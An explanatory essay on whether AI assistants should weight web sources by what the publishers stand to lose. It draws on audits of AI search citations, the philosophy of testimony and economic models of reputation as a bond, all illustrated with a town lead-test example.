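# Should language models weight sources by the reputational stakes behind them?

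## What does an AI assistant do with its sources, and what is a reputational stake?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and summarizing the pages they find. Google places a similar summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites company figures showing that more than two billion people see these Overviews. Most of what such systems pass on is what philosophers call testimony, meaning claims that people accept on someone's word because they cannot check them directly. Sources disagree, and some are mistaken or lying, so a system that writes one answer has to rely on some more than others. One proposal is that it should rely more on the sources with the most to lose. A newspaper's reputational stake, for example, is what it could lose if it were caught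 printing a falsehood, such as its readers, its standing or a lawsuit.

Suppose a resident of a small town asks an assistant whether the local tap water failed its lead test last spring. The assistant's search returns three pages. The local newspaper reported that the water failed. The town's water department says on its website that the water passed. An anonymous Reddit user who claims to work at the laboratory says it failed by far more than the newspaper reported. The assistant has to write a single answer from these sources. Such a mix is ordinary. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found that they relied on both social media such as Reddit and official sources such as government websites.

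### From the question to the answer

The usual design for this job is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that the system fetches for the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, studied this process by asking five assistants about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election, recording more than 15,750 answers. The model writes its own search queries, based on what it already remembers about the subject. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls at all. The wording of a query can exclude a source before anyone has judged it. In the lead case, a query for "official water test results" will favour the department, while one for "lead contamination" will favour the newspaper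 and perhaps the Reddit post.

The user's phrasing may matter too, though probably not much. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked chat assistants from 2025 about 100 debunked claims, sometimes as a fact-checker would and sometimes as a believer looking for confirmation. Low-credibility sites made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's citations for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

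A system that takes a search engine's top results at face value adopts whatever judgement of sources went into the ranking. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had this problem with its early research agents, programs in which a model runs many searches by itself. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic's engineers recall that the agents kept choosing content farms, sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank well, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. It helped to add source weights to the prompt in plain English, as rules of thumb about source quality that people could read and dispute.

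The system then keeps some pages from the list and drops the rest, using different standards from those that ranked them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's Overviews on medical questions, found that they cited only 44.4% of the top five search results. Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending queries, found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in Overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results. It is less clear whether this selection favors more credible sources. In the medical audit, the cited pages scored worse than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria, and commercial health publishers such as WebMD gained at the expense of academic and government sites. Xu and colleagues found the cited domains *more* credible than the results beside them. I don't expect either finding to overturn the other, because the studies covered different subjects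 and measured credibility differently. Xu and colleagues used a domain rating, a single quality score for a whole website, which cannot detect a weak page on a strong site.

The selection varies even more between products. Most pairs of the assistants that Miyazaki and Thompson traced shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. One resident might get an answer drawn mainly from the water department while a neighbour gets one drawn mainly from the newspaper, without either being aware of the difference.

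Suppose all three pages survive. Their text is now part of the model's input, and the model produces its answer a fragment of a word at a time, each with a probability that depends on the whole input and on the parameters fixed by training. The newspaper's weight is the amount by which its name on a passage raises the probability of "failed" relative to "passed", so the system need not look up a trust score. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured weights of this kind. They gave 13 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, building or event, first without sources and then with invented ones attached, and recorded how far the probabilities moved. In general, the probabilities moved towards facts attributed to governments and newspapers and away from those attributed to individuals.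 Nobody wrote that ranking down, and Schuster and colleagues think models absorb it from the habits of trust that run through their training text, which is plausible, though their experiment did not test it.

Developers give some written guidance on how to weight sources, in broad terms. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, calls for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, called for reliable sources on factual questions and, where views differ, for attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", although a claim can have plenty of one and little of the other. Neither company explains in these passages how a model should tell a reliable site from an unreliable one, so much of that judgement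 depends on training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values so that models can use judgement where there are no specific instructions, which if anything leaves more of the weighting to training.

The assistant must also decide how confidently to answer. It can state flatly that the water failed, attribute the failure to the newspaper and add that the department denies it, or call the matter unsettled. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, that the question could not be answered, which was sensible because the two tables were equally plausible. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%. These were older models answering without step-by-step reasoning, and a current assistant may well hedge more often. Still, a confident answer is poor evidence that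 the system had grounds for confidence.

The assistant's last step is to add citations. Readers tend to assume that a sentence came from the page it links to, and they are often wrong. In the medical audit, the cited page supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, and 20.8% of all statements asserted a fact without citing anything. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller problem. Of the 98,020 claims in their Overviews, 4.1% conflicted with the cited page and 7.0% had no counterpart in the text they could retrieve. They also found that the quality of a source had little to do with how faithfully the Overview reported it, so choosing better sources would not by itself make the summaries more accurate. A faithful answer can also be false, as Vykopal and colleagues point out, because the cited page may be disinformation. A link also reveals little about how much the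 page influenced the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures separately whether a page is selected for citation and how it affects the text. The resident could see the department's link under a sentence whose substance came from the newspaper.

### Reliability, reputation and stake

Words like "trusted" and "reputable" cover several things that a weighting rule would have to distinguish. Suppose two more pages turn up on the lead test. One is from a famous national newspaper, celebrated for its political reporting, which has covered twenty water tests and got the result wrong in eight. The other is from the blog of a retired water chemist with 300 readers. She has also written about the results of twenty water tests, and nineteen of her conclusions have held up.

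Reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true. On water tests, the chemist's reliability seems to be high and the newspaper's mediocre; on Senate races, the order probably reverses. People can't observe reliability directly, but they can observe a track record, which is the source's past claims scored against what turned out to be true, here 12 out of 20 and 19 out of 20. Twenty cases is a small sample, and for most sources on most subjects nobody has done the scoring.

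Reputation is what others believe about a source's reliability and character. The newspaper earned an excellent reputation on other subjects that carries over to this one, while the chemist has hardly any reputation outside a small circle. Credibility is how much an audience believes a source, rightly or wrongly, so it varies with the audience. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Readers in Moscow might have found *Pravda* more credible, but neither source's reliability would have changed. For a language model, credibility is the shift in probabilities that Schuster and colleagues measured.

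An assistant mostly relies on reputation proxies, visible signs that people take to indicate reputation, such as a name, a web domain, a title, a follower count or a rating. Researchers use them too. To score the sites that assistants cited, Vykopal and colleagues used a database of ratings for about 8,000 domains and sorted other sites by type, counting government websites as credible and social media as mixed. This method is reasonable for computing averages over thousands of citations, but in the case of the lead test, it would count the water department as credible on the quality of its own water.

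A source's reputational stake is what it would lose if someone exposed a falsehood it had published. The national newspaper has a large stake (subscribers, advertisers, the regard of other journalists, perhaps damages in court), but its record on water is poor, so a source with a large stake can still be unreliable. The chemist has less money at risk, but she writes under her own name and may care a great deal about what former colleagues think of her. Officials at the water department would lose heavily if exposed, but they also gain the most if residents believe the all-clear. The Reddit user has close to nothing at stake, unless the account has built a reputation over years or its owner could lose a job at the laboratory.

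Some pages may have nobody behind them who would lose anything if the page were false. *Synthetic Sources?* estimated that about 16% of the sources AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated, though some of those came from publishers with a reputation to protect. How strongly a reputational stake encourages truthfulness depends on how likely a falsehood is to be exposed and what the publisher would gain from it.

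### How far one report should move the answer

Probability theory gives "weight" an exact meaning. The likelihood ratio is how much likelier a source is to report a claim if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 makes the report worthless as evidence, because the source would have made it just as readily either way. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and one below 1 counts against it. To use the ratio, express the starting belief as odds (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9) and multiply:

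odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose one town in ten fails its lead test, so the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that the local newspaper would report a failure in 90 of every 100 towns where the water failed and, wrongly, in 5 of every 100 where it passed. Its story is then 18 times as likely if the water failed (a ratio of 90/5), which raises the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a 67% chance of failure. The water department would post an all-clear in 90 of every 100 towns that passed, but also in 45 of every 100 that failed. Its all-clear is half as likely if the water failed (a ratio of 45/90), so the odds drop to 1 to 1. Posts like the one on Reddit appear equally often whatever the result, so they don't change the odds. The assistant should tell the resident that the sources conflict and that the conflict is unresolved.

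Multiplying in this way assumes that, given the true result, each source's report doesn't depend on the others. If the Reddit user had only repeated the newspaper's story, the post would add no evidence, even if the user was honest.

A good track record does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. If 19 towns in 20 pass, a chemist who declares every town's water safe will be right 19 times out of 20, but her declarations will have a ratio of exactly 1. Conversely, a source that reports rare events can have a poor track record despite a high ratio. If one town in ten fails, two thirds of the local newspaper's reports of failure are true. If one in a hundred failed, the same reporting habits would produce about 9 true reports and 50 false ones per thousand towns. Only about 15% of the reports would then be true, although each would have the same likelihood ratio as before.

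If a reputational stake works as its advocates hope, editors who fear exposure check harder, the newspaper's false alarms fall from 5 in 100 to 2, and the ratio rises from 18 to 45. But fear of a lawsuit might also keep true stories out of the paper. If its true reports fell too, from 90 in 100 to 40, the ratio would be only 20, and the absence of a story would reassure residents far less than before.

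One view is that a language model should judge a page by its evidence and its fit with what else is known, regardless of who published it. The other is that the model should also consider what the source has at stake, because a source with more to lose from publishing a falsehood has more reason to avoid doing so.

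## Can it be reasonable to believe a claim because of who makes it?

Philosophers have long been suspicious of believing things on someone's word. John Locke wrote in 1690 that having other people's opinions in our heads makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when the opinions happen to be true. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) presents this attitude as a reaction against medieval scholars, who relied heavily on arguments from authority. Few philosophers now go as far as Locke. According to *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018), most agree that people get a great deal of their knowledge from testimony, but disagree about how and when. Reductionists think that a hearer needs independent grounds, from perception, memory or inference, for believing that the speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionists think that a person's word is itself a reason to believe, though other evidence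 can outweigh it.

### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume gave the classic reductionist account in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*. He argued that nothing in the nature of a report connects it to a fact, so people can learn only from experience how often reports are true. Experience shows that people have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and shame at being caught lying. A hearer should therefore trust a report as far as past reports of that kind warrant, and less if the witnesses contradict one another, have an interest in what they claim, or insist too violently. The hearer should also consider how probable the event is, as Romans did when they said they wouldn't believe a tall story even if Cato told it.

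Hume also came close to stating the proposal about reputational stakes. He held that witnesses could give full assurance of a miracle only if they had good sense, integrity and a reputation that gave them "a great deal to lose" if anyone caught them lying. The events also had to have happened so publicly, and in such a well-known place, that exposure would be unavoidable. A large stake was therefore one of several conditions, and it had to come with a high chance of exposure. His counterexample was Alexander, a false prophet who started out in Paphlagonia, a remote region where nobody had the standing to contradict him. Hume thought the philosophers would have exposed him at once if he had started in Athens.

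Someone who reads pages by thousands of strangers can't learn how reliable each author is and has to judge by the kind of source, such as local newspapers or anonymous posts. But every source belongs to several kinds. The water department's page in the lead case is both a government website and an organisation's report on its own possible failure. A reader may have learned from experience to trust the first kind and doubt the second.

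C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has the experience Hume's account requires. People have personally checked only a tiny sample of the reports they believe, and most of what they know about the reliability of doctors or newspapers comes from further reports. Language models rely on testimony even more heavily. A model may be able to run a calculation or inspect an image, but nearly everything in its training text is testimony, including anything about which newspapers to trust. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) suggests that humans may be better off than Coady allows. Small children mostly hear about things in front of them, like the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker sees them too. This gives children early evidence that people tend to talk about what they know, but training on text provides no equivalent.

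Coady's position goes back to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic. Reid argued in 1764 (reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*) that trust has to come before experience. Experience covers only the past, and it can't guarantee that people, who are free to lie, will keep using words honestly. A promise of honesty wouldn't help, because it too would consist of words. Reid concluded that God had given humans two matching instincts, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. He thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and that people lie, as they take medicine, only for some further end. He also thought that children's trust is unlimited at first and shrinks as they meet deceit.

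A reader who followed Reid would believe a stranger's page unless something counted against it. This policy is sensible for the opening hours on a shop's website, but less so where the writer has something to sell, since Reid himself expected people to lie when tempted. His reasons also don't obviously cover the machine-written pages among an assistant's sources, because the instinct he described isn't what leads a text generator to produce true sentences. And default trust gives no guidance when sources conflict. Goldman points out that a hearer may be entitled to believe each of two speakers taken alone, but not both if they contradict each other. In the lead case, the reader would give the newspaper and the water department equal trust at first.

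Whether people trust by default is partly a question for psychologists. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true, as though they had accepted each sentence on reading it. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this generalises, because it made no difference to the participants whether a Monishna was a star. Other researchers later tested sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

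Elizabeth Fricker defended a view related to Hume's but less demanding in papers from the 1990s. She argued that a hearer need not have established that people generally tell the truth, but does have to monitor the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Online, the reader can't see the writer's face or hear their voice. This may not matter much, since the research that Sperber and colleagues review suggests that even trained people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, including the lies of three-year-olds. The reader can still look for other signs on the page, such as whether the writer was in a position to know and what the writer wants from the reader. An assistant could check every page for these signs, while a person would soon tire of it.

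Jennifer Lackey combines the two traditions in *Learning from Words* (2008). On her account, the speaker's statement must be reliable and the hearer must also have positive reasons for accepting it. In one of her examples, a man finds a diary that an alien has dropped, written in what looks like English. Everything in it may be true, but he has no idea whether aliens keep diaries as records, as fiction or as jokes, so he isn't justified in believing it. An assistant can be in much the same position when it reads a page with no named author on an unfamiliar domain, and if it repeats what the page says and is right, it is right by luck.

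Sperber and colleagues think that default trust doesn't explain how people would notice a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. They compare communication to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone keeps a low-level watch that sharpens when somebody behaves oddly. They call the equivalent in communication epistemic vigilance, which means judging how far to trust a speaker from the speaker's competence and motives. Ideally this judgment is specific to the topic and the occasion. For example, Joan may be trustworthy on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Such precision takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. When Willis and Todorov showed participants faces for a tenth of a second, the participants' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73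 with ratings that others made without a time limit. The correlation shows that these impressions are quick and stable, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

Vigilance applies to content as well as to sources. If a source you trust tells you something that clashes with a firm belief, you have to either revise the belief or trust the source less. An assistant therefore can't judge the claim and the source entirely separately. An absurd claim is evidence against its source, but if the source has a good record, the assistant also has reason to reconsider whether the claim is absurd.

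In this account, reputation matters because misleading people whom one deals with repeatedly may bring an immediate gain but leave the speaker worse off in the long run, although Sperber and colleagues note that this depends on how much the speaker cares about the future. Gloria Origgi, one of the co-authors, later argued in *Reputation* (2018 in English) that a flood of information makes people more dependent on other people's evaluations of it, because nobody can check it all. In her view, a competent reader needs to be able to reconstruct how a claim reached them, including who first made it, who vouched for it and what they wanted. An assistant that can run twenty searches is well placed to do this, but it skips that work if it merely recognises a famous name and trusts the claim.

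### Giving one's word

Hume treated a report as a sign from which to infer something else. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that this leaves out a distinctive feature of telling, which is that the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the claim. If someone tells you that the water failed its test and the claim is false, you have a complaint against that person. On this "assurance view", the speaker's acceptance of responsibility is itself your reason to believe, beyond anything it indicates about the speaker's reliability. Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust, which a hearer may accept unless there is evidence that the speaker doesn't deserve it.

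Lackey and other critics reply that an eavesdropper has received no invitation or assurance, yet seems to have as good a reason to believe the speaker as the person in the room does. Assurance also seems worthless when it comes from someone unreliable. Reid similarly remarked that no sensible person takes a man's own word for his honesty. By the same reasoning, a website's description of itself as trusted is no reason to trust it.

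A reputational stake can exist without the responsibility that Moran describes, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve a publisher having to answer for what it prints. A Reddit user who writes "I give you my word" has taken responsibility for the claim but has almost nothing to lose. An official whose private memo leaks might lose a career if the memo proves false, without ever having assured the public of anything.

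Vouching for a claim is like signing for a loan, and the speaker's reputation is like the collateral. The signature creates the obligation, and the collateral is what the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. Lenders ask for collateral because a signature alone doesn't ensure repayment. A reputational stake is evidence about how the speaker is likely to behave, but its strength depends on facts that an assistant would have to find out. It also depends on what the speaker vouched for, because a publisher has little to lose from a falsehood unless it made a definite claim that people can trace to it. A newspaper that writes "a laboratory worker says the water failed" has vouched only for the fact that the worker said so.

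### Choosing between experts

Goldman leaves the debate over default trust unresolved and asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had human laypeople in mind, and a language model's position is different for each kind of evidence.

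A layperson usually can't assess a technical argument directly. Goldman suggests watching how the experts debate instead, because one who answers every objection while the rival answers none probably knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that well-prepared industry advocates will look better than honest scientists in such a debate. A model can often follow the technical argument and judge the evidence itself, so it has less need of this shortcut and less reason to rely on the expert's name. But it can't work out from chemistry what a laboratory measured in one town last spring, so it still has to rely on the source for facts like that.

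Counting heads is riskier. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word, and Goldman proves it with likelihood ratios. When a second source agrees with a first,

combined ratio = first source's ratio × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that it agrees if the claim is false)

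where both chances assume that the first source has already made the claim. Take the local newspaper, whose report of a failed test had a ratio of 18. Suppose that another website copies 80% of the newspaper's stories without checking them. It is equally likely to repeat a true story and a false one, so the second factor is 80/80, and the combined ratio is still 18. Now suppose that the other site phones the laboratory first, and repeats 95 of every 100 true stories but only 20 of every 100 false ones. The second factor is 4.75 and the combined ratio is about 86. Complete independence isn't necessary. The second source only has to be more likely to agree when the claim is true.

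An assistant can often spot copying from shared wording or a common press release, but it is harder to decide whether a body of experts is independent enough. Levy observes that scientists constantly, and properly, depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors can seldom repeat each other's work. Climate contrarians exploit this by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink, and Levy thinks it takes expertise in a field to tell healthy deference from unhealthy. Checking qualifications doesn't avoid the problem because, as Goldman says, they mostly show that established members of a field have found a newcomer's methods and beliefs acceptable. He cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, where credentials were abundant but expertise was doubtful.

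Interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also have chosen more promising drugs to study, but an assistant still learns something useful by looking up the sponsor. A reputational stake is also an interest, and it doesn't always give a source reason to tell the truth. Goldman mentions the professional expert witness, whose reputation among defence lawyers depends on giving strong testimony for the defence.

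Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A model could check track records far better than a person, by collecting hundreds of a source's old claims and comparing them with what happened. This works for election forecasts and product launches. It is much less useful for claims that nobody revisits, and a local lead test may well be one of those.

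Levy argues more broadly that these criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the wrong experts will count those experts' agreement as evidence and believe the wrong people about who is biased. A model whose training has left it with misplaced trust has the same problem, since it will use the sources it favours to vet the others. This is a serious objection to treating the criteria as a foundation for trust. It has less force against track records like those for predicting eclipses, because people can see whether an eclipse happened without trusting any particular source.

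### The charge of fallacy

Students of logic learn not to reject an argument because of who makes it, or to accept one because an authority endorses it. A valid proof is still valid even if a liar wrote it. On this view, an assistant that believes a newspaper over a blogger is making a basic error in reasoning on a huge scale.

Mizrahi also makes an empirical version of the charge in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak because experts share novices' cognitive biases, and because their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. If he is right, an assistant should give less weight to experts' titles when they make uncertain judgements, but a laboratory's report of a measurement is a different kind of claim. Because his objection is about experts' reliability,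 it still allows an assistant to trust any source shown to be highly reliable.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) answers the logical version by distinguishing verification from testimony. In verification, the reader can inspect the support for a claim, as with a proof or a transparent demonstration, so the author's name adds nothing. Testimony, such as "The water failed its lead test", gives the reader no premises to examine. The reader knows only that a particular source, with certain access and motives, chose to say it, so ignoring the source means discarding evidence. Loi thinks most of what AI systems read is testimony, and that a general rule of ignoring sources would therefore be a mistake, even if it sounds neutral.

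Many pages mix the two. An article might use the laboratory's figures to argue that replacing the town's pipes would cost less than treating the water. Loi would have the assistant check the arithmetic without regard to the author, judge the figures partly by who supplied them, and show the user which parts it judged in each way. It should also separate three questions that models tend to conflate in Loi's experiments: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the source really said it.

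Loi thinks a conservative institute's support for a carbon tax may carry more weight than an environmental group's, because the institute risks alienating its own side. This inference from testimony against interest holds only if the speaker really made the claim and risked a loss by making it, and the context shows that the risk bears on reliability. A speaker can also admit a small weakness to seem honest.

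### Loi's two approaches

Loi then describes two ways to write such norms into an AI system. In the "Platonic" approach, designers specify a fixed standard of correct reasoning, judge arguments on logic and evidence alone by default, and treat departures as errors. The label draws on Karl Popper's criticism of political theories based on claims of privileged access to truth. The "Liberal" approach does not privilege any standard of correct reasoning. Its norms are procedural, such as making reasons visible, responding to challenges and crediting costly testimony in context. Each norm must be one that people committed to shared inquiry could not reasonably reject, a test Loi adapts from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

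Loi prefers the Liberal approach because it can use information about sources, which the Platonic default discards, and because nobody can write down the right rules in advance. A progressive who argues for a conservative policy may risk more or less of their reputation than a conservative who argues for a progressive one, in which case a rule that gave both the same credit would be wrong for at least one of them.

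The first reason doesn't settle much. Loi concedes that a sophisticated Platonist could write rules for when expertise or testimony against interest should count. Loi also lists updating by Bayes' rule, the method behind the likelihood ratio, among the formal standards that belong to the Platonic picture of reasoning, yet the likelihood ratio takes the source fully into account. Whether to consider sources and whether to fix the rules in advance are separate questions, and the case of testimony settles only the first. A rule can be fixed in advance while its inputs vary. A formula for a drug dose takes each patient's weight as an input, and a rule for weighting sources could likewise take an estimate of what the speaker risked by making the claim. Loi could fairly reply that the main difficulty is making that estimate well.

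Whether a claim can be verified or must be taken on testimony also depends on the reader. Only someone with the skill and time to work through a long proof can check it. An assistant that answers in a few seconds may trust a spreadsheet it could have checked, and Loi's distinction doesn't determine how much checking it owes the user before it relies on who published the spreadsheet.

Scanlon's test may not settle whether reputational stakes should count. The retired water chemist could reasonably object to a norm that discounts people without a public reputation, but a newspaper that pays for fact-checking could just as reasonably object to a norm that ignores what it has at risk. Loi accepts that two systems following the same norms might weigh the same source differently. An auditor would then struggle to tell a legitimate difference of judgement from a bias, and Loi leaves turning the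 principles into auditable standards to future work.

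## When does having something to lose make a source more truthful?

A newspaper that asks to be trusted because it has something to lose assumes that the risk keeps it honest. Economists have studied that assumption since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and manufacturers rather than newspapers, and found that it holds only under fairly specific conditions.

### Talk and signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that don't directly help or harm the speaker, whether true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still be informative. Listeners act on what they hear, so a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to be truthful. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, would be miserable in the wrong one. The company can therefore believe what she says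 about her ability. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, the company can no longer rely on what she says.

Most sources fall between these two cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly overlap with the listener's can still be informative, but only in rough terms, and that communication can be more precise the closer their interests are. Suppose that contamination in a town is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the water department always wants residents to think it is 10 points lower than it is. If residents believed exact figures, the department would subtract 10. If they corrected for this by adding 10, it would subtract 20. But residents can still rely on two rough categories. Let "minor" mean 0 to 70, so that residents who hear it assume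 an average of 35, and let "serious" mean 70 to 100, so that they assume 85. When the true figure is 80, the department wants residents to believe 70, so it truthfully says "serious" because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is. If the department wanted to shift beliefs by 25 points or more, residents couldn't rely on even these two categories. An assistant could reasonably give some weight to the department's word that a problem is serious and hardly any to its exact figure.

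Some statements are harder to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to information that a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. A department that posts the laboratory's signed certificate is near the second end. Readers have reason to be suspicious if the department could easily have posted the certificate but posted only a sentence.

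A speaker can also send a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would cost a dishonest or low-quality sender too much. In the classic example, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), some workers produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who got the education would end up with 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker would end up with 1.25, and so will get the education. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. The signal works because it costs more for the workers it is meant to exclude, and employers couldn't use it to identify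 the better workers if it cost everyone the same.

Publishing a laboratory's full data is a hard-to-fake signal if a reporter who has the data can do it in minutes, while one who doesn't would have to invent hundreds of plausible readings.

### Reputation as a bond

A reputational stake is more like a bond, a sum that someone deposits in advance and forfeits for breaking the terms, than like a costly signal or cheap talk. A newspaper spends nothing extra to print "the water failed", so the sentence isn't a costly signal, but it isn't quite cheap talk either, because the newspaper's reputation may suffer badly later if the sentence is false. An honest person who posts a bond gets the money back, whereas Spence's productive workers have to pay for their education. Spence saw costly signals as a substitute for reputation among people who, like most job seekers, are in the market too rarely to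 build one.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when such a bond is big enough. In their model, buyers discover a product's quality only after paying, no court enforces promises, managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and a cheated customer immediately tells all the others. Firms still cheat if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because a firm that makes no profit on its customers loses nothing when they leave. To keep a firm honest, customers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The future premiums the firm would lose must be worth more than what it could gain by cheating once. By this reasoning, a newspaper that barely breaks even has little to lose as a business, however alert its readers are, although its journalists may still have careers to protect.

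It also matters whether the firm can resell or reuse its assets. Klein and Leffler argue that firms end up spending their premiums on things they can't resell, such as a logo or a carpet cut to fit one shop, and that this spending serves as collateral. A newspaper could sell its office building after a scandal, so the building isn't part of its stake, but its name would lose its value. A content farm has almost no collateral, since it can move its articles to a new domain for a few dollars. Klein and Leffler assumed that a disgraced firm couldn't start again under another name, but online it often can.

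They also found that the bond fails if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its last period, the firm has no future sales to protect, so it will cheat. Customers expect this and refuse to pay a premium, which leaves the firm with nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If customers know only that the firm will close at some point, premiums can still keep it honest. A campaign website on the eve of an election is similar to a firm with a known closing date.

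### The condition for honesty

Call the source's gain from a false report G, the probability of exposure p, and the loss on exposure L. A lie brings in G for certain and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth G − pL. A source that cares only about these consequences will tell the truth when

G ≤ pL

Much of the loss usually consists of future income. Suppose a source earns v in every period for as long as readers trust it, and that exposure would end this for good. Suppose also that it values income one period from now at a fraction δ of income today. This fraction is called the discount factor. Exposure then costs it δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

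G ≤ p × δv/(1 − δ)

If v is 10 and δ is 0.9, a source caught lying would lose 90. If half of all falsehoods are discovered, it will lie only for a gain above 45. A publisher that doubts it will survive the year might have a δ of 0.5. It would lose only 10 if caught, so it would lie for any gain above 5.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived a related condition for sellers tempted to "milk" a good name by cutting quality before customers notice. It applies well to news, because readers may never find out that a story was false, whereas people who buy a bad washing machine usually find out. In Shapiro's model, the profit margin that keeps a seller honest is the interest rate times the saving from poor quality, divided by the chance that customers detect the poor quality. Suppose checking a story properly costs 20 more than printing a rumour,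 and the interest rate is 5% per period. The newspaper then needs a margin of 1 per story if readers always notice a bad story by the next period, and 10 if they notice only one in ten. Slow detection raises the required margin in much the same way as unlikely detection.

We can use this condition to calculate how much weight a source's report deserves. Suppose the temptation to publish a falsehood, G, varies from story to story and is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The source publishes a falsehood whenever G exceeds pL, and it reports 90% of true stories. Before reading its report, you think the claim has a 30% chance of being true.

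| Chance of exposure (p) | Loss on exposure (L) | pL | Tempting falsehoods published | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 80 | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 160 | 16 | 84% | 1.07 | 31% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 1.13 | 33% |

In the first row, the likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, which raises the odds from 3 to 7 to 13.5 to 7. With a loss of only 20, the source is as likely to publish the claim if it is false as if it is true, so its report should not change the odds. The third source has as much to lose as the first but will probably get away with lying, so its report should barely change them. It would need a stake of 800 to deserve the same weight as the first source. The last source has an eighth as much to lose as the third but deserves slightly more weight because it is certain to be caught. A large stake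 therefore adds little weight when exposure is unlikely. An assistant that looked only at a publisher's fame or wealth would be estimating L and ignoring p.

The chance of exposure also depends on the claim, because a false claim is generally more likely to come to light if it annoys somebody who can disprove it. If the local newspaper wrongly reports that the water failed its lead test, the water department can publish the certificate the next morning. If the department wrongly announces that the water passed, the truth may come out only through a leak or an independent test. So the newspaper takes the greater risk on this story, even if the department has more to lose.

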